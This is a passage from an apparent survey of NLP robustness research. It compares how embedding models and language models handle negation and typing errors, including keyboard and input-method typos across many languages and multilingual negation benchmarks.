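| Sentence-T5 base | Questions and answers, inference pairs | 0.936 | 0.910 | 0.741 |
| Sentence-T5 XXL | Questions and answers, inference pairs | 0.939 | 0.954 | 0.662 |

For the first MPNet model, a negated sentence is closer to the original than a misspelled one. A search engine using this model would tend to rank a sentence with the opposite meaning above one with a typo. Whether this is an error depends on the task. "The drug is approved" and "The drug is not approved" both answer the question "Is the drug approved?", so training a model to match questions with answers does little to separate them. But a system for finding sentences with the same meaning has to distinguish the two.

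MPNet's architecture is the same in all three rows, so the training data must explain most of the difference. Inference pairs include contradictions, and training pushes the vectors of contradictory sentences apart. Inference pairs made up only 0.24% of the 32-dataset mixture used to train the third MPNet model, which probably explains why its vectors for negated sentences are still close to those for the originals.

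Training without pairs of a sentence and its negation does less to teach a model to separate the two. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the high similarity of these pairs to the way models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, which are often the same in plain and negated sentences.

Sentence-T5 XXL handles both kinds of edit well, at least by this measure. Training SimCSE on inference pairs also moved misspelled sentences closer to the originals and negated ones further away. Resistance to typos and sensitivity to negation therefore don't always conflict. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, training BERT on synonyms made it worse at handling antonyms.

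HEROS provides less evidence on affixal negation. Changing "illegal" to "legal" removes a negative prefix, but Chiang and colleagues count this change as an antonym and don't report such cases separately. In the SimCSE model trained without labels, antonyms lowered similarity to 0.828, more than negation did, so replacing an important word evidently moved the vector further than adding a short one.

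#### Newer encoders

In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) also applied typos and negations to the same texts. They tested how well embedding models match a claim on social media to an existing fact-check. Ignoring "not" is an advantage in this task, because the same fact-check covers "Covid-19 is as deadly as flu" and "Covid-19 is not as deadly as flu", so a negated claim should still match.

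The table shows the change in mean average precision, in percentage points. This score is higher when the right fact-check appears nearer the top of the results.

| Model | Fewest typos | Most typos | One negation | Double negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L12 | −8.2 | −13.6 | +3.5 | +4.4 |
| MPNet (many datasets) | −8.3 | −8.4 | +0.2 | −4.2 |
| Sentence-T5 large | −2.1 | −5.4 | −27.2 | −14.7 |
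| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | −0.7 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −2.9 |

The results for MPNet and Sentence-T5 fit the pattern in HEROS. Sentence-T5 resists typos but places negated claims farther from the fact-checks they should match. Its performance fell less with double negation, which roughly restores the original meaning, so it may be responding to meaning and not just to the word "not".

SFR-Embedding-Mistral, built on a 7-billion-parameter decoder, was barely affected by either edit. It may still be sensitive to negation, because the negated claim's vector could move a long way and remain closer to the right fact-check than to any other. The typo set also included abbreviations and slang, so it doesn't test character edits alone.

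Other recent tests give different results on how hard negation is for embedding models. *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that negating a sentence led to errors in 29% of cases, and that negation and antonyms were harder for the models than replacing a word with a more general one. *ALEE* (2026), which covers many languages, found that negation was the easiest of four changes in meaning, although every model still made errors.

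Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, compared adding "not" to short Dutch descriptions of skills with adding a harmless article such as "the", so that both edits added one word. A Dutch version of BERT placed the negated phrases further from the originals, and the similarity scores for the two edits overlapped by only 2%. FastText, an older model, placed the negated phrases closer to the originals than the phrases with an added article. But Keuren and colleagues inserted the words at random positions, so some of the negated phrases were probably ungrammatical.

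### Are attention layers too smooth to handle negation?

There is also a mathematical argument that attention itself makes models insensitive to negation. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *On the Regularity of Attention*, prove that attention is Lipschitz continuous as long as its input vectors stay within a bounded region. This means that there is a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and y,

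‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · d(x, y)

Here f(x) is the layer's output, d(x, y) is the distance between the inputs, and the left side is the distance between the outputs. If two inputs are 0.1 apart, their outputs can be at most 0.1 × L apart.

Nearby inputs therefore get nearby outputs, which should help with typos and other noise. Vuckovic and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that this may also explain why language models complete both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". Adding "not" changes the input slightly but reverses the meaning, so the outputs may be too close for a classifier to tell apart.

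The distance d depends on token vectors, not letters. Each text is represented as a set of equally weighted points, and d is the average distance the points must move to turn one set into the other. If an edit replaces one of a text's N tokens with a token δ away, d is at most δ/N. Changing "now" to "not" therefore produces a smaller d in a long text than in a short one.

#### An example with a classifier

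Suppose a classifier answers "yes" or "no" depending on which side of a flat boundary the output vector falls. The vector for "The drug is now approved" is on the "yes" side, 3 units from the boundary. This distance is the margin. Suppose also that a typo moves the input by 0.5 and that changing "now" to "not" moves it by 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

| L | Largest shift after the typo | Largest shift after "not" | Can the answer change? |
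|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Not after either edit |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | Only after "not" |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | After either edit |

With L = 2, the classifier must answer "yes" to the negated sentence, which is wrong. With L = 4, the typo cannot change its answer, but "not" still can. With L = 10, the bound rules out neither error, because a large L allows large changes in the output without requiring them.

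The bound therefore forces a failure only if L times the input shift is smaller than the margin. For a fixed query, and with values equal to keys, Vuckovic and colleagues prove the inequality with

L = 2n · (steepest slope of G) · (diameter of the input region) / (smallest value of G)

where n is the length of the vectors and G is e raised to the attention score. Take vectors of 1,024 numbers, as in BERT-large, and suppose that the scores for one query range from −5 to 5. G then ranges from about 0.0067 to 148. The slope times the diameter must be at least the difference between these values, so L is at least 2 × 1,024 × 148 / 0.0067, or about 45 million.

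With a constant that large, the theorem places almost no limit on the effect of "not". Vuckovic and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be large in practice. They also note that ordinary dot-product attention has no finite L if the input vectors can be arbitrarily long, although the vectors in a trained model are bounded. The layers may be much smoother than the theorem guarantees, but showing this would require measuring trained models.

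#### What the experiments suggest

HEROS provides evidence against smoothness as the main explanation. The three MPNet models have the same architecture but respond very differently to negation. Training can change how smooth a layer is, but making MPNet less smooth should also have made it much more sensitive to typos. From the first MPNet model to the second, similarity fell by 0.240 for negated sentences but only 0.031 for misspelled ones.

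BERT's results also count against the idea that it is too smooth in general. Its predictions often stayed the same when "not" was added, but swapping one pair of letters lowered its sentiment accuracy by about 14 points. A typo can replace one token with several, so it may move the input further than "not" does. If so, smoothness can't be what makes a model both resist typos and respond to "not", because any Lipschitz constant L small enough to guarantee that the typo can't change the answer also guarantees that "not" can't.

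A model that handles both edits must therefore respond more strongly to some changes than to others of the same size. Sentence-T5 XXL seems to do this, but other models may not, because the size of a shift inside a model often poorly reflects the change in meaning. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that rewording a text without changing its meaning sometimes altered a model's internal vectors more than changing the meaning did.

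### Contractions and misspelled negations

The negation in a contraction can depend on an apostrophe. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "can't" into "can" and "'t", which keeps the negation separate. It does this only for a straight apostrophe, so the curly one that many word processors insert produces different tokens. Dropping the apostrophe gives "cant", which is one edit away from both "can't" and "can", two words with opposite meanings.

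Contractions can also cause problems in training data. SNCSE, a method that trains encoders on automatically negated sentences, made some models but not others more sensitive to negation in HEROS. Chiang and colleagues suspect that SNCSE's negation rules overlooked contractions and so produced poor examples.

No published test appears to measure how models respond when the negation itself is misspelled, as in "nto", "dont" or "cant". HEROS puts typos only in verbs and adjectives, so it never misspells "not". One of its typos, "illiegal", is in a word with a negative prefix, but the results don't separate such cases from other typos. Tests with random typos must sometimes alter a "not", but an average over all words would hide the effect.

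These misspellings could be especially harmful, because context often can't reveal the intended word. In "The aproved drug is on sale", the rest of the sentence helps identify "approved". In "The drug is nto approved", both "now" and "not" would fit, so the model has to rely mainly on the letters. If it ignores "nto", it is left with "The drug is approved".

A good test would start with pairs of plain and negated sentences that the model answers correctly, then misspell the negation. As a control, it would put the same kind of typo in another word of similar length. If the model gave the plain sentence's answer much more often when the typo was in the negation than when it was in the control word, it would be losing the negation and not just reacting to a typo. The test should report each misspelling separately, because "dont" is common online and a model may have learned it as a word, while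 "nto" is much rarer.

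## Typing errors across languages and scripts

Most of the typo tests described so far used English. The same corruption rate can do more or less damage in another language, because the amount of information in each character varies between writing systems, and so do the typing mistakes people make.

A choice among 26 letters carries at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits of information. Chinese has more than 10,000 characters, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check* (2023), and a choice among 10,000 carries up to 13.3 bits. The actual amounts are lower because some letters and characters are much more common than others.

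We can compare the five-letter English words from the earlier calculation, in which noise replaces 10% of the characters at random, with two-character Chinese words.

| | English word, five letters | Chinese word, two characters |
|---|---|---|
| Stays intact | 59% | 81% |
| Has exactly one wrong character | 33% | 18% |
| What remains after one error | 4 of 5 letters | 1 of 2 characters |
| Has only wrong characters | 0.001% | 1% |

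The noise damages only 19% of the Chinese words, less than half the share of English ones, but each damaged Chinese word is harder to recognise. "Computar" is still recognisable as "computer", but if the first character of 电脑 ("computer") is wrong, the word could be 大脑 ("brain") or anything else that ends in 脑. Even if the noise damaged the same share of words in both languages, the damaged Chinese words would still be harder to recognise.

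The harm a typing error does also depends on the language's grammar. In Polish, dropping one letter from "czytam" ("I read") gives "czyta" ("he reads" or "she reads"). Polish speakers usually leave out the pronoun, so the verb ending may be the only sign of who is reading. A similar error does less harm in French. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) give the example of "je veut" for "je veux" ("I want") in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. The verb ending is wrong, but "je" still shows that the subject is "I".

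### Errors made through an input method

Replacing characters at random imitates Chinese typing errors poorly. Many people type the sound of a word in Latin letters, using a system called pinyin, and software known as an input method editor (IME) converts the letters into characters. *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) points out that many characters share the same pinyin, and that people usually don't type the tones that would distinguish some of them.

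In *CSCD-NS* (2022), a collection of native speakers' errors in everyday writing, over 97% of the wrong Chinese characters sounded the same as the right one or similar to it. In an older count, cited in the 2023 study of spelling checkers, 83% of errors involved similar sounds, 48% involved similar shapes, and 35% involved both. An error can also change the number of characters. In an example from *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction* (2025), 曲安 ("qu an") became the single character 圈 ("quan").

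A typical Chinese typing error resembles writing "weak" for "week". Every character is real, and often the resulting word is too. The filters that English typo tests use to exclude real words would therefore remove many of the most realistic Chinese errors.

Japanese typists also use an IME, and one slip can change much more than one character. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of a typist who wants 参加 ("participation"), typed as "sanka". If the typist enters "sanak" instead, the IME may produce the meaningless 三亜k. A typist who enters "sanka" correctly but picks the wrong candidate may get 酸化 ("oxidation"), which is pronounced the same way.

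Mibayashi and Ohshima tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. Swapping or replacing letters consistently lowered accuracy, while substituting a wrong word that sounds the same had little effect. The sound-alike errors may simply have been rarer, since only 10% of the words that appeared on a prepared list of sound-alikes were changed, so the result doesn't necessarily show that models are good at recognising words by their sound. The swaps exchanged two randomly chosen letters, not necessarily neighbours, which could produce errors like 三亜k that a real typist would probably notice and correct.

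In Korean, a typing error can change part of a visible character, because the letters, called jamo, combine into syllable blocks. Someone who misses one key in 감기 ("a cold") gets 가기 ("going"). In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) applied five types of keyboard error to 35,030 exam questions. When an error affected 25% of the syllables, the accuracy of EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a Korean–English model, fell by up to 10 percentage points. Removing 25% of the spaces had almost no effect.

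Lee and Lee also trained a probe to detect typos from the models' internal vectors, then tested it on a type of error absent from its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.97–0.99 for swapped jamo, which break up the syllable block, but only 0.84–0.92 for missing final consonants, which always leave a valid block. Errors that produce valid text seem to be harder to detect from the internal vectors, as well as from the text itself.

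### Simulated typos in twelve languages

The broadest of the recent keyboard tests is by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. Their typo generator, MulTypo, covers 12 languages but not Chinese, because its method assumes that each key produces a character directly. To make a typo, MulTypo does the following:

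1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as a four-letter one.
2. It picks a position in the word, never the first letter and more often one near the end.
3. It deletes the letter, replaces it with its left or right neighbour on that language's keyboard, inserts such a neighbour after it, or swaps it with the next letter. It swaps only letters that a touch typist would type with different hands.

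A rate of 10% means one typo for every ten words. MulTypo does not edit numbers, including number words such as "three", which avoids changing the right answer to a maths problem.

At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. MulTypo generated the errors in half the sentences, and a naive method that used the same four operations but ignored the keyboard layout generated the rest. In English, people found an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the naive ones. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic, where it scored 6.0 and the naive method scored 6.6.

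These judgements show that the errors look plausible, not that people make them at the same rates. For Armenian, Bengali and Georgian, more than half of the judges had only basic knowledge of the language.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The five tasks were sentence inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), answering questions about a passage, answering exam questions, solving school maths problems, and translating to and from English. Typos generally hurt performance most in maths and least in sentence inference.

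The next table shows the relative drop in the average score at a 10% typo rate. A negative number means that the score rose.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 | Tasks not included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | none |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% | none |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% | none |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% | none |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | none |
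| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% | exam questions |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% | sentence inference |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% | exam questions, maths |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in Latin-alphabet languages with plenty of training text. The averages mostly fit this, but the last three rows aren't directly comparable with the others because those languages are missing some tasks. Greek has no results for maths, the most fragile task, and Bengali has none for sentence inference, the least fragile. Among the five languages with all the tasks, only Hindi had a drop of more than 8% in every family. English was not always the most robust, since the Qwen models lost less in German and French.

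A comparison on a single task gives some support to their conclusion. Zhao and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on 60 competition maths problems in five languages, and heavy noise generally harmed performance more in Russian and Bengali than in English, German and French. With only 60 problems per language, the size of the differences is uncertain.

#### Naive, simulated and real typos

Naive typos usually reduced performance more than MulTypo's did. For Qwen3-4B, the difference was statistically significant at every typo rate in maths and in questions about a passage. In translation, it was significant only at the 70% rate, and in the other two tasks it was never significant.

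Zhao and colleagues also used real typos that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues had collected from Wikipedia's edit history. The table shows the average maths scores of Gemma 3-4B in English, German, French and Hindi.

| Typo rate | Naive | Wikipedia | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

In Zhao and colleagues' results, MulTypo was usually the mildest of the three. Across five tasks and three typo rates, it left the model with the highest score in 12 of 15 cases. This contradicts their statement that its effect generally lies between those of the other two.

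The MulTypo paper suggests that models cope better with realistic typos because they have seen similar ones in training. But MulTypo also leaves first letters and numbers unchanged, and these are often important. If the naive method could alter numbers, that alone might explain much of the gap in maths. The Wikipedia collection includes some edits that turn one real word into another, so not all of its edits preserve the meaning.

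### When English loses the most

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found the opposite ranking of languages when they used typos from Wikipedia. They searched its edit history for pairs of words that differed by one character, and used these pairs to alter test sentences in six languages. In sentence inference, mBERT lost 10.6 points in English but only 3.0 in Hindi.

This is partly because the languages didn't receive the same amount of noise. The method was meant to alter up to 20% of the words in a sentence, with a maximum of four, but it could alter only words in its typo collection, which had 9,370 entries for English and 3,300 for Hindi. The table shows the results for the largest model, mT5 with 13 billion parameters. The last row is a rough calculation that isn't in the paper. It assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the number of altered words.

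| | English | German | French | Hindi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words altered | 14.0% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 9.2% | 15.5% |
| Points lost | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Points lost per 1% of words altered | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

English had the largest total loss, but Hindi had the largest loss per altered word. With mBERT, however, English had the largest loss even per altered word, so unequal noise across languages can't be the only reason.

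The typos also altered more verbs in the English sentences (4,475) than in the German, French and Spanish ones (between 2,227 and 2,537). Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues suggest that this is why the typos did more harm in English, since changing a verb usually affects a sentence's meaning more than changing an adjective or adverb. The contrast with MulTypo's ranking may therefore be due more to the edits, and to the older models in this test, than to the languages.

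### Attacks in Indian languages

Adversarial tests have similar problems. Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, attacked four encoders in 12 Indian languages. The attack hides each word in turn to find which matter most to the prediction. Starting with the most important word, it tries single-character changes, keeps the most damaging one, and moves on to the next word until the prediction flips.

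The study compared random character replacements with replacements that sound or look similar to the original. In one Hindi review, changing "bekaar" ("useless") to "vekaar" changed the prediction from negative, at 99% confidence, to positive, at 88%. The letters for "b" and "v" look alike in Hindi's script. The table shows sentiment classification accuracy, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Clean | Random | Similar sound | Similar look |
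|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERT | 93.7% | 19.4% | 27.6% | 46.2% |
| MuRIL | 85.5% | 10.1% | 18.9% | 23.4% |
| XLM-R | 81.4% | 17.6% | 23.7% | 37.3% |
| mBERT | 63.6% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 20.8% |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models are slightly less vulnerable to more natural errors. However, the random attack could probably try more replacements, which makes any search more likely to succeed. Against IndicBERT, the random attack queried the model about 44 times per text, compared with 29 for the attack using similar-looking characters.

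### Polish, Czech and English

Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages*, asked whether rich inflection makes models easier or harder to fool. They ran four attacks on BERT-style topic and sentiment classifiers. TextBugger changes characters, inserts spaces and sometimes replaces words, while TextFooler, WordNetTextFooler and BERT-Attack replace whole words. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under TextBugger and TextFooler.

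| Task | Language | Labels | Average words per text | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | English | 4 | 38 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| Topic | Polish | 34 | 186 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Topic | Czech | 37 | 247 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Sentiment | English | 2 | 211 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| Sentiment | Polish | 2 | 129 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Sentiment | Czech | 3 | 50 | 8.0 | 22.6 |

In Walkowiak and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler, which replaces words, lowered accuracy more than TextBugger on all six datasets. They nonetheless describe TextBugger as the most effective attack and conclude that character edits may be more disruptive than replacing words.

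Under the TextBugger attack, English had the most robust topic classification and the least robust sentiment classification. Differences in inflection can't easily explain both results. The datasets and models differ by language, and the English topic classifier had only four labels, compared with 34 and 37 for the others.

#### Attention heads linked to inflection

Walkowiak and colleagues then looked inside one multilingual model, XLM-R, after training it on Polish and English reviews. Some Polish nouns keep the same form in several grammatical cases, while others change their endings. The researchers replaced nouns in Polish reviews with synonyms of one kind or the other, and used a fast approximation of activation patching to estimate which connections in the model affected its prediction. They call the most important connections a circuit.

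Five first-layer attention heads appeared in the circuit for nouns with changing endings but not in the circuit for other nouns. This is reasonable evidence that the heads respond to inflection, although the test used only 244 examples of each kind.

The evidence that these heads make the model more robust is much weaker. On text altered by TextBugger, the circuits for changing endings averaged 56.4% accuracy across six sizes, compared with 52.2% for the circuits for the other nouns. This advantage came from the smallest circuits, which have 50 connections. Without them, the averages are 50.5% and 51.5%, about the same as guessing between two labels. The smallest circuit for changing endings was also more accurate on clean text, at 89% compared with 70%, so its advantage may have little to do with resisting attacks.

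### Scrambled text in over 120 languages

Before these typo tests, researchers had compared languages by scrambling text. In *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages*, Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022) tested XLM-R, mBERT and the character-level encoder CANINE, which has no tokenizer. They used eight tasks and, for each text, compared the original with 42 versions made by completely shuffling characters or tokens, swapping neighbours, or moving longer blocks.

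Character edits can cause *local* damage, which breaks up pairs of neighbouring characters, or *global* damage, which moves characters far from their original positions. Changing "approved drug" to "drug approved" causes mostly global damage. Changing "approved drug" to "parpvode rdgu" moves no letter more than one place, but no pair of neighbouring letters inside either word survives in its original order.

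In most languages, performance fell as local damage increased, while global damage predicted performance much less well. Testing CANINE and shuffling whole tokens both gave the same result, so re-segmentation can't be the main reason. One exception was PAWS-X, where moving words around lowered performance a lot because sentences with nearly the same words can have different meanings.

Local damage was less closely linked to performance in languages written with Chinese characters than in those using other scripts. Their average score fell from 0.18 to 0.08 as damage increased, while the average for Latin-script languages fell to 0.03. Clouâtre and colleagues suggest that this is because scrambling can turn "water" into "rtawe" but can't break up 水, the single character for water.

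Scrambling can still hurt predictions in Chinese, however. When *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested mBERT on predicting hidden words, fully shuffling the sentence lowered the model's accuracy in Chinese from 44.3% to 2.3%. Predicting an exact word probably depends more on word order than most of the earlier tasks did. Typing errors in Chinese replace one character with another, so keeping characters whole does not protect against them.

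### What a fair comparison must hold constant

None of these comparisons between languages controls for everything that could affect the ranking. One such factor is accuracy on text without errors, because typing errors can't lower a model's accuracy much in a language where it is already low. *Detecting Languages Unintelligible to Multilingual Models through Local Structure Probes* (2022) found that models tended to perform worse in languages where scrambling the text had less effect.

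The relative drop doesn't fully correct for this, because it counts lucky guesses as ability. Suppose that typos lower a model's accuracy on four-option questions from 85% to 75% in one language and from 40% to 35% in another. The relative drops are almost equal, at 11.8% and 12.5%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so a better measure is

share of ability lost = (clean − edited) / (clean − guessing)

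This gives 10/60, or 17%, for the first language and 5/15, or 33%, for the second.

Another option is to test only questions that the model answers correctly in both languages, but some of those answers may be lucky guesses. With four options per question, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 40%, so half of its correct answers are luck. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would remove many of the lucky guesses.

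Comparisons across languages also need to match the number of tokens per word, before and after the edit. A correctly spelled word in one language may already be split into as many tokens as a misspelled word in another. In the models that Clouâtre and colleagues tested, most Chinese characters had their own token, so a wrong character would usually replace one token with another without changing how the text was split. Researchers could select words with the same number of tokens in each language and edits that add the same number of tokens, then repeat the test on a model without a tokenizer.

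Tests should use typing errors that people make and fail to notice. For Chinese and Japanese, this means introducing mistakes into the typed letters or the choice among candidate words, then running the result through a real input method editor (IME). Introducing errors at an equal rate per keystroke is fairer than at an equal rate per visible character, but it still includes errors that typists would correct at once. Collections of uncorrected errors avoid this problem, provided they are large enough to cover the same kinds of words in each language.

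Native speakers should check that each edit preserves the meaning. They would probably reject more edits in a language like Polish, where one letter can change who did something, so researchers should report how many edits they removed and replace them to keep the edit rates equal across languages. Edits that change only the grammar could be grouped separately, because correcting "je veut" to "je veux" is a different skill from noticing that "czyta" ("he or she reads") has a different subject from "czytam" ("I read").

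## Negation across languages

English has negative affixes such as "un-", but it negates most sentences with the separate word "not". In Czech and Turkish, ordinary negation is part of the verb, and a tokenizer may not give it a separate token. Findings about "not" therefore may not apply to these languages.

| Language | He slept | He did not sleep | Parts of the negated version |
|---|---|---|---|
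| Vietnamese | Anh ấy ngủ | Anh ấy không ngủ | he + not + sleep |
| French | Il a dormi | Il n'a pas dormi | he + *ne* + has + *pas* + slept |
| Finnish | Hän nukkui | Hän ei nukkunut | he + not + slept |
| Czech | Spal | Nespal | not-slept |
| Turkish | Uyudu | Uyumadı | sleep-not-past |

Vietnamese is the easiest case. Its negation word, "không", is common and has spaces around it, so most subword tokenizers should give it its own token, as they do "not". Chinese also has a separate negation word, 不, but it puts no spaces between words, so a tokenizer can merge 不 with a neighbouring character. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 不高 ("not tall"), which can be a single token.

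French negation has two parts, as in "ne ... pas" ("not"). The tokenizer can separate them easily, but the model has to combine them, because "ne" also begins "ne ... plus" ("no longer") and "ne ... jamais" ("never"). In "Il n'a pas dormi" ("He didn't sleep"), the "n'" indicates that a negation is probably coming but not which one, so only a decoder's vectors from "pas" onwards can reflect the full meaning.

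Czech negates a verb with the prefix "ne-", so the tokenizer has to either split the verb after "ne" or have a token for the whole negated verb. Some words that begin with "ne" are not negated, such as "nebe" ("sky"), just as "uncle" does not contain the English prefix "un-".

Turkish is the hardest case. It negates a verb with a suffix, usually "-ma" or "-me" depending on the vowel before it, and the endings for tense and person follow. Each verb therefore has many negated forms, most of them too rare to have their own token. The same "-ma" can also turn a verb into a noun. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) gives the pair "duymadı" ("did not hear") and "duymayı" ("hearing", as the object of a sentence). The two words differ by one letter, and only the first is negated.

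### Inference pairs in five languages

*A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs* (Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues, 2021) was an early multilingual test, covering English, Bulgarian, German, French and Chinese. Each inference pair consists of a premise and a hypothesis and is labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or, if neither applies, "neutral".

A model can label a negated item correctly for the wrong reason. In the data that Hartmann and colleagues started from, items with a negation were contradictions unusually often, so a model could score well by answering "contradiction" whenever it found a "not". To detect this, they removed the negation and tested the model again:

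| Premise | Hypothesis | Label with "not" | Label without "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| My grandfather was (not) a nice man | My grandpa was the nicest guy you'll ever meet! | contradiction | neutral |
| The rabbis were (not) impressed by these signs | It was certain that the rabbis saw the signs | entailment | entailment |

A model that ignores negation fails the first item when "not" is removed, and one that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction can fail the second, where the negation is irrelevant.

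They used lists of negation cues for each language to find sentences with exactly one cue. Annotators then removed the cue, corrected the grammar and labelled the new item. They threw out sentences that no longer made sense, such as one about a deaf friend who can listen to music. The edited sentences were about as natural as the originals, judging by the average probability mBERT gave to their tokens, which changed by no more than 0.01 in any of the five languages.

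Removing the negation changed the correct label in 69.4% of the English items, 67.2% of the German, 70.1% of the French, 71.9% of the Bulgarian and 53.5% of the Chinese. Much of the difference for Chinese comes from entailments. When the negated premise entailed the hypothesis, the premise without the negation still entailed it in 46% of the Chinese items, compared with 17% of the English ones.

These shares affect any comparison between languages. A model that labelled every negated item correctly and then ignored the edit would be correct on 46.5% of the edited Chinese items but only 28.1% of the Bulgarian ones. Its score would be higher in Chinese even though it handled negation no better there.

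The main finding was that models which labelled a negated item correctly often failed on the same item without the negation, even when the negation was irrelevant. In those cases, the negation did not affect the correct label, so the model had probably relied on the negation cue itself. But the most frequent cues in all five languages were separate words, such as Bulgarian "не" ("not"), so the results are little evidence of how models handle negation inside a verb.

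### Lost negations in machine translation

Translation provides evidence on a wider range of languages. In *It's not a Non-Issue*, Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) studied systems built only for translation, which had been entered in an annual competition in 2018 and 2019. For five languages, they compared the systems' English output with a human translation and marked each sentence where the system had clearly got the negation wrong.

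| Source language | Usual negation of a verb | Negated sentences | Share with a negation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Suffix | 460 | 17.2% |
| Lithuanian | Prefix | 164 | 11.0% |
| Russian | Separate word | 218 | 8.3% |
| German | Separate word | 281 | 7.5% |
| Finnish | Negative verb | 185 | 2.7% |

In one Turkish sentence, the writer tells people who can't take criticism from voters not to run for office. The best system translated this as a statement that they were candidates. The source ends in "aday olma", meaning "don't be a candidate", but "olma" on its own can also mean "being". The system may have treated the negative suffix as the one that forms nouns, although Hossain and colleagues don't suggest this. It correctly translated the sentence's other negated verb, "can't take".

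Hossain and colleagues scored how similar each language's negation is to English negation, using features such as word order and whether the negation is a separate word. Languages more like English had fewer errors, except for Finnish, which had the fewest despite a low similarity score. The researchers suggest that Finnish negation is easy to detect because the negative verb is a separate word with only a few forms. Of the 185 Finnish sentences, 175 contained at least one easily identified cue.

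The Finnish result also suggests that complex word forms alone don't cause the errors. Finnish words take many endings, like Turkish ones, but Finnish uses a separate word for negation. In this small sample, whether the negation is a separate word seems to matter more than similarity to English, since the two languages that negate with affixes had the most errors.

With only five languages, other explanations are possible. In 2018, human judges rated the best Turkish system far below the best German one (0.045 against 0.413, on a scale adjusted for how strict each judge was), so the Turkish system may have made more errors of every kind. But overall quality doesn't explain the low Finnish error count, since the best Finnish system scored only 0.153. The gap between Turkish and Finnish, about 79 errors against 5, is too large to be chance, but the gap between Russian and German could be.

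The human ratings also show why percentage changes can mislead. The best Turkish system's rating was 68.9% lower on negated sentences than on all sentences, but it fell only from 0.045 to 0.014. The rating of the best Russian system of 2018 fell by 38.6%, but the absolute drop was larger, from 0.215 to 0.132.

Developers could easily have overlooked such errors. Only 9.6–20% of the source sentences contained a negation, and common automatic measures score a translation by its overlap with a reference translation, which a missing "not" barely lowers. For Chinese-to-English translation, system rankings by BLEU, the best-known of these measures, had a correlation of 0.80 with human judges' rankings on sentences without negation, but only 0.47 on sentences with it.

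### Words that need a negation

Words such as "any", "anymore" and "ever", which linguists call negative polarity items, normally need a negation or a similar trigger. "She does not drink milk anymore" is standard English, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. A model that is insensitive to negation has no basis for favoring the first sentence, so researchers can use these words to test whether a model registers negation without asking it a question.

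BLiMPPI, which Güven and colleagues published in October 2026, contains 12,866 such minimal pairs in 33 languages. A program made most of them by removing the negation from a real sentence or replacing it with a positive word. Some use other triggers, such as questions. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

Many of the languages, unlike English, require a negated verb with words like "nobody". In Polish, "Nobody came" is "Nikt nie przyszedł", literally "nobody not came", and leaving out "nie" makes the sentence ungrammatical. The 12 multilingual models did about equally well in languages with and without this rule, although one might expect such a regular pattern to be easier to learn.

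These models averaged 92.0% across the 33 languages, and the best, Gemma-3-27B, scored 97.9%. All 12 scored above 98% in English, but they averaged 77.7% in Icelandic and 84.3% in Slovak. The Icelandic set has 47 pairs, and the number of pairs ranges from 6 for Indonesian to 4,199 for Russian, so the scores for the smallest sets are uncertain.

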